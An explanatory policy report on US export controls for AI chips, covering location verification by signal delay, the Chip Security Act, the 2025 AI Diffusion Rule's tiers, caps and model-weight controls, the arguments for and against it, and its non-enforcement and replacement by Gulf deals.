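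No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so:

Maximum distance in kilometers = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometers away, since the signal can't travel faster than light in a vacuum. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which makes the true limit closer to 100 kilometers, and the chip also needs time to compute its signature. The 150-kilometer limit ignores both factors so that it holds even if someone finds a faster connection.

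Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in Johor, across the border in Malaysia. If the answer takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers of the server. The southern coast of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is more than 1,900 kilometers away, so an answer from there would take at least 12.7 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

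Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A slow connection may cause an honest owner to fail the test, but a smuggler cannot make a chip in China appear to reply to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds without extracting the chip's key and putting it in another device near the server. The method therefore depends on how well the hardware protects the key.

The location test works less well near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply within about a millisecond to show that the chip is not in China, and many chips outside China would fail. The test also does not identify who is using a chip, so a company in Shenzhen could rent one in Johor that passes every time.

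CNAS recommended verifying chips' locations through software and argued that BIS could start without a new law, by making regular proof of location a condition of export licenses. That condition could now apply more widely because exports to more of Southeast Asia require licenses. A chip that stops responding may be broken or offline, but if hundreds of one buyer's chips stop responding, BIS would know where to send inspectors.

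### The Chip Security Act

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give Commerce 180 days to require location verification for exported AI chips. Sellers would have to report credible signs that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Commerce and the Defense Department would also study further security features, which Commerce could later require. The act is one of the three chip measures in the annual defense bill, which had not become law as of December 9, 2026.

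Nvidia has argued that a mandatory government-controlled feature would be a back door that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips. Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking and shutdown features in the H20. If this distrust led buyers to switch to Huawei, the act would harm the industry it is meant to protect.

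Supporters reply that a location test only requires the chip to sign a number, and does not need to read the customer's data or be able to switch off the chip. Nvidia itself has built optional software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays, which makes it hard to argue that any such test is inherently unsafe. But smugglers can leave an optional test off, so it will not catch them unless BIS or Nvidia treats a missing location report as a warning sign.

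Nvidia's objection is stronger against features that might follow location tests, such as a remote shutdown switch. Whoever controlled the switch, or broke into it, would have power over data centers around the world. Congress could address much of the objection by requiring location tests and expressly ruling out shutdown switches.

Nvidia's influence over these decisions has probably weakened. When Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, Patel and colleagues expected restrictions on China to advance much faster without their most prominent opponent. Huang has since returned, but Nanos and colleagues think policy will not go back to what it was. His resignation cannot explain everything that followed. Lawmakers had already put the Chip Security Act into the defense bill in July, and BIS issued its November rule a week after he resigned, which was hardly enough time to write it.

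## What the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required

In January 2025, four months before members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader response to chip diversion. The rule required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. It exempted small orders and most buyers in allied countries, and limited how much computing power everyone else could buy. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models for the first time. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

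### The controls before 2025

The October 2022 rule restricted AI chips mainly for China. A year later, BIS extended the license requirement to cover more than 40 countries, drawn from its existing lists of countries of concern but excluding those it also counted as partners. The additions included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and the other Gulf states, which were on the missile technology list, as well as Vietnam, Pakistan and Central Asia. Most buyers elsewhere, including in Malaysia, India, Brazil and Poland, could still get AI chips without a license.

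Each sale to a data center in the Gulf needed its own license, even if the data center took deliveries every month. In October 2024 BIS therefore opened its validated end user program, which had previously covered approved buyers in China and India, to data centers. BIS vets a buyer once and adds it to a public list, and sellers can then ship to it without individual licenses. Data centers that accepted security conditions could join from any country to which chip exports required a license, except those under a US arms embargo.

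### Why BIS extended the controls to the whole world

BIS made the license requirement worldwide partly to prevent diversion. It wrote that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls. The headquarters test already required a license for such sales, but a seller that did not know who owned its customer would not apply for one, and BIS might never learn of the shipment. BIS expected the worldwide requirement to let it see where chips were going and who would use them.

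BIS was also concerned about large clusters of chips that nobody had diverted. Its earlier controls addressed the harm that military and intelligence services could do with even a few chips, while the Diffusion Rule dealt with the much larger numbers needed to train an advanced model. BIS argued that such a model could help people without expert knowledge make chemical or biological weapons, or support powerful cyberattacks, and that someone might steal it. BIS therefore wanted the largest clusters to be in countries where theft and misuse were least likely. Spreading the technology in stages would also give the government time to study the risks of each generation of models before the next one went abroad.

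BIS weighed these risks against the benefits of exporting. Foreign companies might find uses for AI that American ones would not, and American developers might need data centers abroad to serve foreign customers. BIS therefore combined a universal license requirement with many exceptions.

The risk of diversion is a reason for the rule to make sellers report where their chips go, but its limit on the number of chips makes sense mainly if a large cluster in a friendly country is dangerous even when every chip stays there.

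### Three groups of countries

The worldwide license requirement covered chips in entry 3A090.a, such as the H100, and computers that contain them. Slower data center chips in entry 3A090.b still needed a license only for the countries BIS had covered since 2023. BIS also widened an existing exception so sellers could export fast gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090, to most of the world without a license.

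The requirements for large orders of data center chips depended on the buyer's location and usually on where its ultimate parent company was headquartered. Lawyers and journalists soon called the resulting groups of countries Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, as in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were included: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests.

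A company in one of the 18 allied countries could buy any number of AI chips without a license, provided its ultimate parent was also from Tier 1. A German company with a Swiss parent did not qualify. The buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to put the chips to a prohibited use and not to pass them to anyone from outside Tier 1 without permission from BIS. It also had to promise not to rent them to companies from outside Tier 1 for training the most advanced models. Sellers had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving at least 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. (TPP, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, is 15,832 for an H100.)

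Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them and for their companies anywhere in the world. It rewrote the paragraph of the regulations that contained the presumption, then amended that paragraph a year later to allow case-by-case review of the H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The Diffusion Rule also moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into the section containing the new worldwide requirement. Holland & Knight (2026) attributes exporters' later confusion about the test to this move.

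The remaining countries, roughly 150, were in Tier 2. They included close American partners such as Israel, India, Singapore, Poland and Switzerland, as well as the Gulf states.

### The country cap

BIS gave each Tier 2 country an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The rule set a presumption that BIS would approve licenses until a country reached its cap. After that, BIS would deny them. The cap limited the total that a country could have installed under these licenses by the end of 2027, and was not an annual quota. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward the cap, and a chip stopped counting if its owner lost it, scrapped it or sold it abroad.

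BIS set the cap in computing power, so it allowed fewer chips as chips became faster. About 21,900 of Nvidia's B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each, would have used up a country's whole allocation.

The cap was the same for every Tier 2 country, whatever its population. It allowed India one H100 for about every 29,000 people and Iceland one for every eight. A government could double its country's allocation, to about 99,800 H100s, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. BIS had listed no countries as having done so when it published the rule.

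Buyers within a country competed for the same allocation, so BIS tried to stop them from reserving chips they might never order. Each license application needed a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and licenses would generally last one year instead of the usual four. BIS also set up a public dashboard showing how much of its allocation each country had used. The dashboard was last updated on February 10, 2025, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

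### Small orders and factories

A buyer outside Tier 3 whose ultimate parent was also outside Tier 3 could receive chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. That is about 1,700 H100s, far too few to train one of the most advanced models. These chips did not count against the country cap, because BIS counted only chips it had licensed.

The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, because using a distributor would have made it harder to tell who was receiving the chips. The buyer had to certify that the order would not put it over the annual limit, and the seller had to give BIS a copy of the certification. The seller also had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of more than 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The Census Bureau, which collects export declarations, created a code for these shipments and described it in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*.

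Subsidiaries shared one limit with their ultimate parent, so a company could not get more chips by ordering through several subsidiaries. But 30 unrelated companies in one country could together buy about 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the country's three-year cap. This mattered little for training large models as long as the companies really were separate and kept their chips. A smuggler who set up 30 front companies with different owners on paper could have used the same exception, though each company would have had to lie in a certificate that went to BIS.

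A separate exception covered chips moving through the supply chain. Many companies assemble and store servers in Tier 2 countries, and without the exception every delivery to one of their factories would have needed a license. BIS let private companies from outside Tier 3 receive chips for development, production or storage, and did not count these chips against the host country's cap. Companies could not use the chips to train models, and they had to keep records of how many chips entered and left each factory and update them at least every six months.

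With so many exceptions, BIS estimated that the rule would add only about 800 submissions to its workload.

### Universal and national validated end users

A company that wanted to build large data centers in Tier 2 could apply to become a validated end user. BIS split the 2024 validated end user program into two kinds of approval. Universal approval let a company build data centers in any country outside Tier 3, while each national approval covered one country. Chips bought under either did not count against the country cap.

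Universal approval was open only to companies that had their own headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Tier 1. BIS limited where they could put their chips, measured as a share of all the AI computing power that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- No more than 25 percent could be outside Tier 1.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside Tier 1.
- An American company also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States.

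An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have needed to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in Tier 2, with at most 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed to spread them across at least four countries to reach the full 25 percent. A Japanese or French company would have had no domestic minimum.

Because the limits were percentages, they grew with the company, which favored the largest cloud companies. Under universal approval, an American firm with 100,000 H100s could have put no more than 7,000 in any one Tier 2 country.

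Companies from anywhere outside Tier 3 could apply for national approval, which gave each company a fixed allocation for each country. The table converts the allocations to H100s, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Period | Maximum installed (millions of TPP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| April–June 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
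| October–December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS designed these allocations to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. The company could have had 120,000 H100s in early 2026, so BIS apparently expected leading developers to need about that many in early 2025.

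Any number of companies could get national approval in the same country. If five had been approved in Brazil, they could together have had 1.6 million H100s there by 2027, 32 times the country cap. The cap therefore limited what buyers could get without accepting BIS's security conditions, not how much computing power a country could have. BIS said it hoped the cap would encourage buyers to apply for approval.

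National approval could also depend on diplomacy. Under one passage of the rule, BIS "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a company. Another passage requires an arrangement between a Tier 2 company's own government and the United States. Under the stricter reading, a Tier 2 company could meet every security standard and still be refused because its government had no agreement with Washington.

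### Three orders under the rule

For example, a university in Chile could have bought 1,000 H100s without a license, because their combined TPP of 15.8 million was below the small-order limit of 26.9 million. The university would have had to order directly from an exporter and sign the certificate. The exporter would have had to notify BIS before shipping, because the order was larger than 3.2 million TPP.

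If the university had already received 800 H100s that year, it could have bought only about 900 more under the exception. It could then have waited until January for the rest or asked the exporter to apply for a license. The exception applied to the "ultimate parent entity" that owned the chips. The rule did not specify whether a state university shared a limit with other public bodies, so a public university might also have had to ask BIS.

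Whether an order needed a license also depended on the type of chip. An order for a thousand B200s would have needed one because their combined TPP is about 36 million. BIS would have presumed approval as long as Chile had enough of its allocation left, and the order would have used less than 5 percent of the country's total allocation.

Suppose a company in the UAE planned a data center with 100,000 H100s, or 1.58 billion TPP. Exporters had needed a license to send AI chips to the UAE since 2023, but the quantity had no published limit. Under the Diffusion Rule, the whole country could get only about half that many H100s through ordinary licenses. Even if the UAE government had doubled the cap by giving assurances, the company would have been about 200 chips short, and no other buyer in the country could have received a license.

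The company would therefore have needed national approval, which would have allowed it about 60,000 H100s by June 2025 and almost exactly 100,000 by the end of the year. In return, it would have had to show that it had no ties to the Chinese military and did not depend on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment. If its network ran on Huawei equipment, it might have had to replace that equipment. It would also have needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to respect them, and would normally have had to give BIS a list of its customers.

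BIS also wanted national applicants to show how they would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. It suggested measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers. Supporters of the Chip Security Act later proposed the same method for exported chips in general.

The approval would also have barred the UAE company from using its chips to train a closed model in the UAE with 10²⁶ or more operations unless it got separate permission. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s can perform that many operations in about a month. The company could still have trained smaller models and run large ones for customers.

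Suppose an American cloud company wanted to build in Malaysia, where it had not needed a license before. With universal approval, the number of chips it could put there would have depended on how many it owned elsewhere. If it had the equivalent of 800,000 H100s in total, including the new site, it could have put up to 56,000 of them in Malaysia. That is more than Malaysia's country cap, but these chips would not have counted against the cap. If the company already had 160,000 in other Tier 2 countries, the 25 percent limit would have left only 40,000 for Malaysia.

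BIS planned to decide on complete applications for universal approval within 30 days. A company had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a site that was not in its original application. The owner of the chips had to apply, even if a Malaysian firm owned the building and employed the guards, and BIS could ask that firm for written assurances. If another company operated the chips, it needed its own universal approval.

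The American company might have been able to put more chips in Malaysia with national approval, which would have allowed it 100,000 H100s there by the end of 2025. The 7 percent limit exceeds that number only for a company that owns more than 1.4 million H100s. But the company would then have needed a new approval for every other Tier 2 country, and BIS might have sought assurances from Malaysia before approving exports there.

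It could also have applied for an ordinary license, but the regulations were unclear about the outcome. One paragraph set a presumption of approval for any company headquartered in Tier 1. The next applied the country cap to all chips going to a Tier 2 country. Either way, chips licensed to a company that was not a validated end user would have counted against Malaysia's cap, according to BIS, leaving fewer for Malaysian buyers.

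### The control on model weights

Limits on chips affect where developers can train a model, but anyone who obtains the finished weights can run it with far fewer chips than training required. BIS pointed out that a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, and that one theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to a model's abilities. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that developers build in to stop a model from helping with weapons.

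BIS created an entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It used training operations as a proxy for ability because performance tends to rise with them, and said it would consider better measures if they became available. It chose 10²⁶ because the weights of models trained with fewer operations were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

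BIS counted fine-tuning and other later training toward the total, along with some of the computation behind artificial training data. Suppose a developer trained a closed model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, then used it to write 30 percent of the training text for a second model, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Because more than 10 percent of the second model's training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer would have to count the first model's training as well. The total would be at least 1.3 × 10²⁶, so BIS would control the second model. Without this provision, developers could have transferred much of a large model's ability to a smaller one outside the control.

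Companies from Tier 1 could receive controlled weights without a license and store them in any country outside Tier 3, but sites outside Tier 1 had to meet BIS's main security conditions. Companies from Tier 2 needed a license, and BIS applied a presumption of denial. An American developer could therefore have stored its best model's weights in its own secure data center in Malaysia, but could not have given them to a Malaysian company without a license.

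BIS extended the control to foreign developers through a new foreign direct product rule, which treated model weights as a product of the chips used to train them. If a French company used Nvidia chips in Paris to train a model above the threshold, the weights could come under US jurisdiction even if no American had worked on the model. The company would then have needed a US license to send them to a customer in Brazil.

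The control covered copies of the weights, not the use of a model over the internet. A Brazilian company could still have sent questions to the French model and received answers. BIS saw this as a way to let other countries benefit from advanced AI without giving them the weights.

### Why open weights were exempt

BIS did not control model weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also valued open models because small companies had used them to build translation tools, and independent researchers could study their risks and develop defenses against misuse.

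The exemption also covered models adapted from open ones if the additional training stayed within a limit. The regulation set this limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a figure based on the best open model, whichever was higher. BIS's explanation of the rule gives the first number as 2 × 10²⁵, probably in error, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ is a quarter of the basic threshold.

Closed models were also exempt if they were trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. The threshold could therefore rise. If someone released an open model as capable as one that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, closed models trained with fewer than 3 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer be controlled.

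The comparison included open models from any country, so if a Chinese developer had published a strong enough model, American companies would have been free to export the weights of many of their own. If open models had caught up with the best closed ones, the control would have covered almost nothing. BIS said it would keep monitoring open models and might act if the risks grew.

### Security conditions for data centers

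Validated end users had to protect their data centers to FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS also required windowless server rooms and, at each site, either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Operators needed procedures to prevent anyone, possibly including a host government, from seizing the chips.

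People who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a Tier 3 country could not have unescorted access to the data center. Former employees of companies from Tier 3 countries needed extra vetting. Operators also had to run a program to detect staff who might steal chips or data.

Some conditions were meant to protect model weights. Operators had to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organization used. They also had to monitor how fast data could leave through each connection and limit it to what the connection needed for its legitimate purpose. Any connection through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less had to be a narrow interface that allowed only certain tasks, such as answering questions. A trillion weights stored as 8-bit numbers take up 1,000 gigabytes, which can be copied in six months at about 63 kilobytes per second.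 An ordinary home internet connection is much faster than that, so the narrow-interface requirement would have applied to almost any connection.

Operators had to report to BIS twice a year on the number and type of chips at each site, including any they had lost, scrapped or sold. They had to keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. They needed a plan for protecting chips in transit and had to report any theft or tampering within 30 days. If a company broke the conditions, BIS could withdraw its approval in one country or worldwide.

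These conditions addressed several weaknesses that smugglers have exploited elsewhere, because BIS would have known who owned the chips and where they were supposed to be. But the conditions applied mainly to validated end users. A buyer that stayed within the small-order limit did not need guards, an outside assessor or a way to prove where its chips were.

### The planned dates

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before its official publication. Companies could use the new license exceptions immediately, and BIS began counting licensed chips against the country caps that day. Companies did not have to comply with the new license requirements until May 15, which was also the deadline for public comments. Chips already on their way to a buyer on May 15 could arrive under the old rules until June 16.

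Data centers had until January 15, 2026, to meet the most demanding conditions, which covered basic security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. BIS planned to review the allocations every year with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and it set no figures for after 2027.

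## The case for and against the Diffusion Rule, and how it ended

Companies began attacking the Diffusion Rule before BIS published it, because a draft had leaked. On January 5, 2025, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the software and cloud company Oracle, wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent and hand it to China. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, said officials had drafted the rule in secret and that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers.

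Finkle's complaint about gaming computers doesn't fit the final text well, because BIS widened the exception for gaming cards. Glueck's figure is also hard to believe. Epoch AI estimates that everyone outside the United States and China accounts for only about 18 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022, and that includes allies that could buy without a cap. But Oracle did have a lot to lose. Three months earlier, it had announced an investment of more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and the rule would have let it build less there than larger cloud companies could, because the limits were percentages of each company's total computing power.

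Some companies and analysts defended the rule. Anthropic told the government that the rule would keep China away from powerful AI infrastructure and let the United States set the standards for AI. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, explained the reasoning behind it in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025). He and Janet Egan of CNAS also discussed the rule on a Lawfare podcast, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025).

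Defenders of the rule argued that controls aimed only at China let chips reach it through other countries. They also argued that without a worldwide rule, the largest data centers might move to places with cheap power and weak security. They believed the United States could set security terms because it dominated the supply of chips, and that buyers would accept those terms because they had no good alternative.

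### Leaks through third countries

Heim told Frazier that a company in China can get around a China-only control by having chips smuggled in from a neighboring country, or by leaving them there and using them over a network. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that adding controls on one risky country at a time doesn't solve the smuggling problem. BIS had extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of diversion, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The paper predicts that if Washington added controls there, smugglers would move on, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America.

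Later events support them. In November 2026 BIS added Brazil to its list of diversion risks along with four Southeast Asian countries, and within weeks smugglers were reportedly looking to Europe.

It is less clear that the Diffusion Rule would have stopped the leaks. A buyer in Germany or the Netherlands could have ordered any number of chips after signing a certificate, so a smuggler there would only have had to lie on it. Elsewhere, each company could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. The Carnegie Endowment analysts thought this was more than research and small businesses usually need. They wanted to cut the limit to about 300 and double it each year for three years as chips improved. Thirty front companies could then have bought 9,000 H100s in the first year instead of 51,000.

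The rule also did little to restrict chip rentals. Heim acknowledged that it governed where chips were and who controlled them, but only to a small extent who used them remotely. A Chinese company could therefore have kept renting chips in Malaysia for most purposes.

Defenders could reply that certificates and advance notices would at least have shown BIS where to look, and that a false certificate is easier to prosecute than a resale several owners later. But BIS would have needed staff to read the notices and visit the buyers. Egan called BIS chronically underfunded and said it made no sense to broaden its job so much without new technology, processes or resources.

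### Where the largest data centers are built

BIS wanted the largest clusters to stay in the United States and its close allies. The Carnegie Endowment analysts warned that without limits, cheap labor, subsidies and flexible regulations would draw AI data centers abroad, as they had drawn other industries. They singled out the Gulf states, which they said do not share US interests. A host government could spy on a data center, let Chinese companies use it or seize it.

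One objection to the rule is that the United States cannot supply electricity fast enough for all the data centers its companies want to build. The rule partly addressed this by placing no cap on Canada, Norway and Australia, which all have large energy resources. Supporters of building in the Gulf want more than those exemptions. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* calls the region's appetite for scale and speed "an external accelerator" for Washington. The institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) predicts that Gulf data centers aligned with American companies could outscale China's exports of its own AI technology to the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

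Whether this benefits the United States depends on how long the alignment lasts. A contract can end, or a government can change its policy, while the chips are still in its territory. The rule did not prohibit large data centers in the Gulf, but it favored American operators. Heim said he trusted Microsoft more than a state-backed local company to build a data center in the UAE.

The argument about weak security was incomplete because the rule's requirements for guards, vetted staff and protected model weights did not apply to American data centers. Moving a chip within the United States is not an export. Heim pointed out that most leading models are trained in the United States, and that thieves usually steal data by hacking rather than by physically taking hard drives. Keeping a model in Texas does not protect it from hackers, but Congress and the courts have power over a data center there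 that they do not have over one in Abu Dhabi.

The caps on location were a rough substitute for security standards. The Carnegie analysts wanted to drop the one that barred an approved American cloud company from putting more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one middle-group country. They thought it added little protection beyond the security conditions and the overall limit of 25 percent.

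### Leverage and the cost of ranking countries

Heim describes computing power as a strategic leverage point that the United States can use to influence how AI spreads. All the leading AI chips are American designs, and the other countries most important to making them were in the rule's top group. The rule offered chips in return for stronger security and fewer ties to China, and Heim says a country could not align itself with both the United States and China.

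The Biden administration had already used this leverage in the UAE, where it spent months negotiating conditions for data centers that Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, wanted to build together. It never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Egan argued that officials could not repeat this for every project, and praised the rule for publishing its terms, since governments usually make national security decisions in secret. In the rule, BIS likewise cited the Export Control Reform Act's requirement that its regulations be "transparent, predictable, and timely".

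By publishing the terms, the US also published a ranking of countries. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, compared the three groups to first class, coach and no ticket. Egan said that other governments make similar judgments, but normally in private. She expected little immediate effect on most companies and countries but warned that the perception mattered.

The rule put ten members of the European Union in the top group and seventeen in the middle one. On the day BIS announced it, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, said it was concerned about restrictions on selected member states. It argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods move freely between members. If a German company sold a server to a Polish one, German and EU law would treat the sale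 as ordinary domestic trade, but the US rule would treat it as a reexport that might need a license.

Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, objected too. Poland is a NATO member on Russia's border, and the rule put it in the same group as countries with no security ties to the United States. Heim told Frazier and colleagues that most countries would notice no difference because they had never planned a cluster of 100,000 chips. A month later the European Commission announced plans for four "gigafactories" in Europe with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Filling one in Poland with Nvidia's B200s would have required 3.6 billion TPP, more than four times the country's cap. Even with national approval, the operator could not have installed all the chips until October 2026.

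India and Israel also complained, according to the Carnegie Endowment analysis. India had the clearest practical case because of its size. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, was planning a data center of about one gigawatt, enough to power roughly 555,000 B200 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. The country cap would have allowed about 21,900 of these chips. National approval would have allowed Reliance about 140,000 by 2027, about a quarter of what the site could power.

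The rule's defenders conceded much of this. Heim thought the top group too rigid and wanted published conditions for joining it. The Carnegie analysts proposed adding Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU to that group and raising India's cap. These changes would have kept the basic design while removing the limits that did the most diplomatic damage for the least gain in security.

### Whether buyers would turn to Huawei

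Nvidia and Oracle warned that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones. If that happened, the United States would lose the sales and its influence over how the data centers were run.

When BIS published the rule, few Chinese AI chips appeared to be in use abroad. Heim had checked an Epoch AI database of about 800 models. It listed the training hardware for about 250 of them, and only two had been trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. A colleague who surveyed data centers around the world had found few with Chinese AI chips. Heim judged Huawei's best chip at the time to be at least four years behind Nvidia's, with worse software, and doubted that Huawei could make enough of them to export.

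Evidence from later in 2025 supported the same conclusion. In May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors, but withdrew the statement a day later. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. If each chip matched Huawei's 910C, the year's output would have equaled about 160,000 H100s, little more than the combined caps of three countries. Any exports would also have left Chinese companies with fewer chips.

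This evidence does not show what would have happened under the caps, because no buyer ever faced them. A government that expected to run out of American chips in 2027 might have started helping another supplier in 2025. Egan doubted that many governments would pay to do this. She compared AI chips to critical minerals, where Western governments had talked for eight or nine years about reducing their dependence on China without achieving much. Heim was more cautious and recommended rechecking the balance every six months or every year.

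Washington also tried to make Huawei's chips legally risky to buy. When BIS announced it was dropping the Diffusion Rule, it stated in guidance that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov/FCW. It soon softened this to a warning about the risk of using them. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably used American technology without a license to design or make the chips.

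### The administrative burden

BIS ultimately called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The version Egan read was 168 pages long. A seller had to work out the buyer's location and ultimate parent, the computing power of the order, what the buyer had already received that year and which of several exceptions applied. Heim said the largest cloud companies already met most of the security conditions, but he expected newer and smaller providers to struggle. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was confident that the company could comply fully.

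Scrapping the rule, however, leaves officials with licensing work it would have reduced. Before 2025, each shipment to the Gulf needed its own license, and the rule would have replaced many of those licenses with a single approval. The Carnegie Endowment analysts expected the main alternative, separate deals with each government, to require dozens of negotiations and thousands of license decisions, more than the Commerce and State Departments could handle. They predicted that officials would then either concede too much or accidentally delay exports.

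### The May 2025 announcement

In January 2025, Egan expected the rule to give the new administration a useful starting point, because companies that disliked it would have to propose something better. The administration instead dropped it without a replacement. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had told officials not to enforce the rule. It called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a simpler replacement.

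The announcement was a press release, and it did not change the regulations, because an agency generally has to publish a new rule to remove an old one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, points out in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that two versions of the release described the department's action differently. One said the department had "announced" a rescission, and the other said it had "initiated" one.

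Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the department should have submitted the announcement to Congress. The department had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion. In May 2026 GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, because the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. GAO also concluded that the blanket decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting it.

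GAO cannot cancel a policy, so its decision did not bring the Diffusion Rule back into use. But it showed companies that they had little protection against later enforcement. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and a later administration might not have felt bound by a press release. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply.

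### Deals with the Gulf and the export program

President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement with many technology executives. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes his approach there as more transactional than Biden's. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, said it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments presented plans for a data center campus that would eventually use 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

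If each chip is counted as a B200, 500,000 chips come to 18 billion TPP, about 23 times what the Diffusion Rule's cap would have allowed the UAE over three years. G42's share alone would have been 3.6 billion TPP a year. Under the rule, G42 could have had 5.1 billion TPP in total by 2027 if it had national approval. The deal would have given it that much in less than 18 months.

The administration's first approvals were much smaller. Licenses for chips going to the UAE began to arrive only in the autumn of 2025, a delay that bears out the Carnegie analysts' warning about slow negotiations. In November the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. If each chip has about the same TPP as a B200, that is 1.26 billion TPP per company. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a company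 with national approval 1.58 billion TPP by then.

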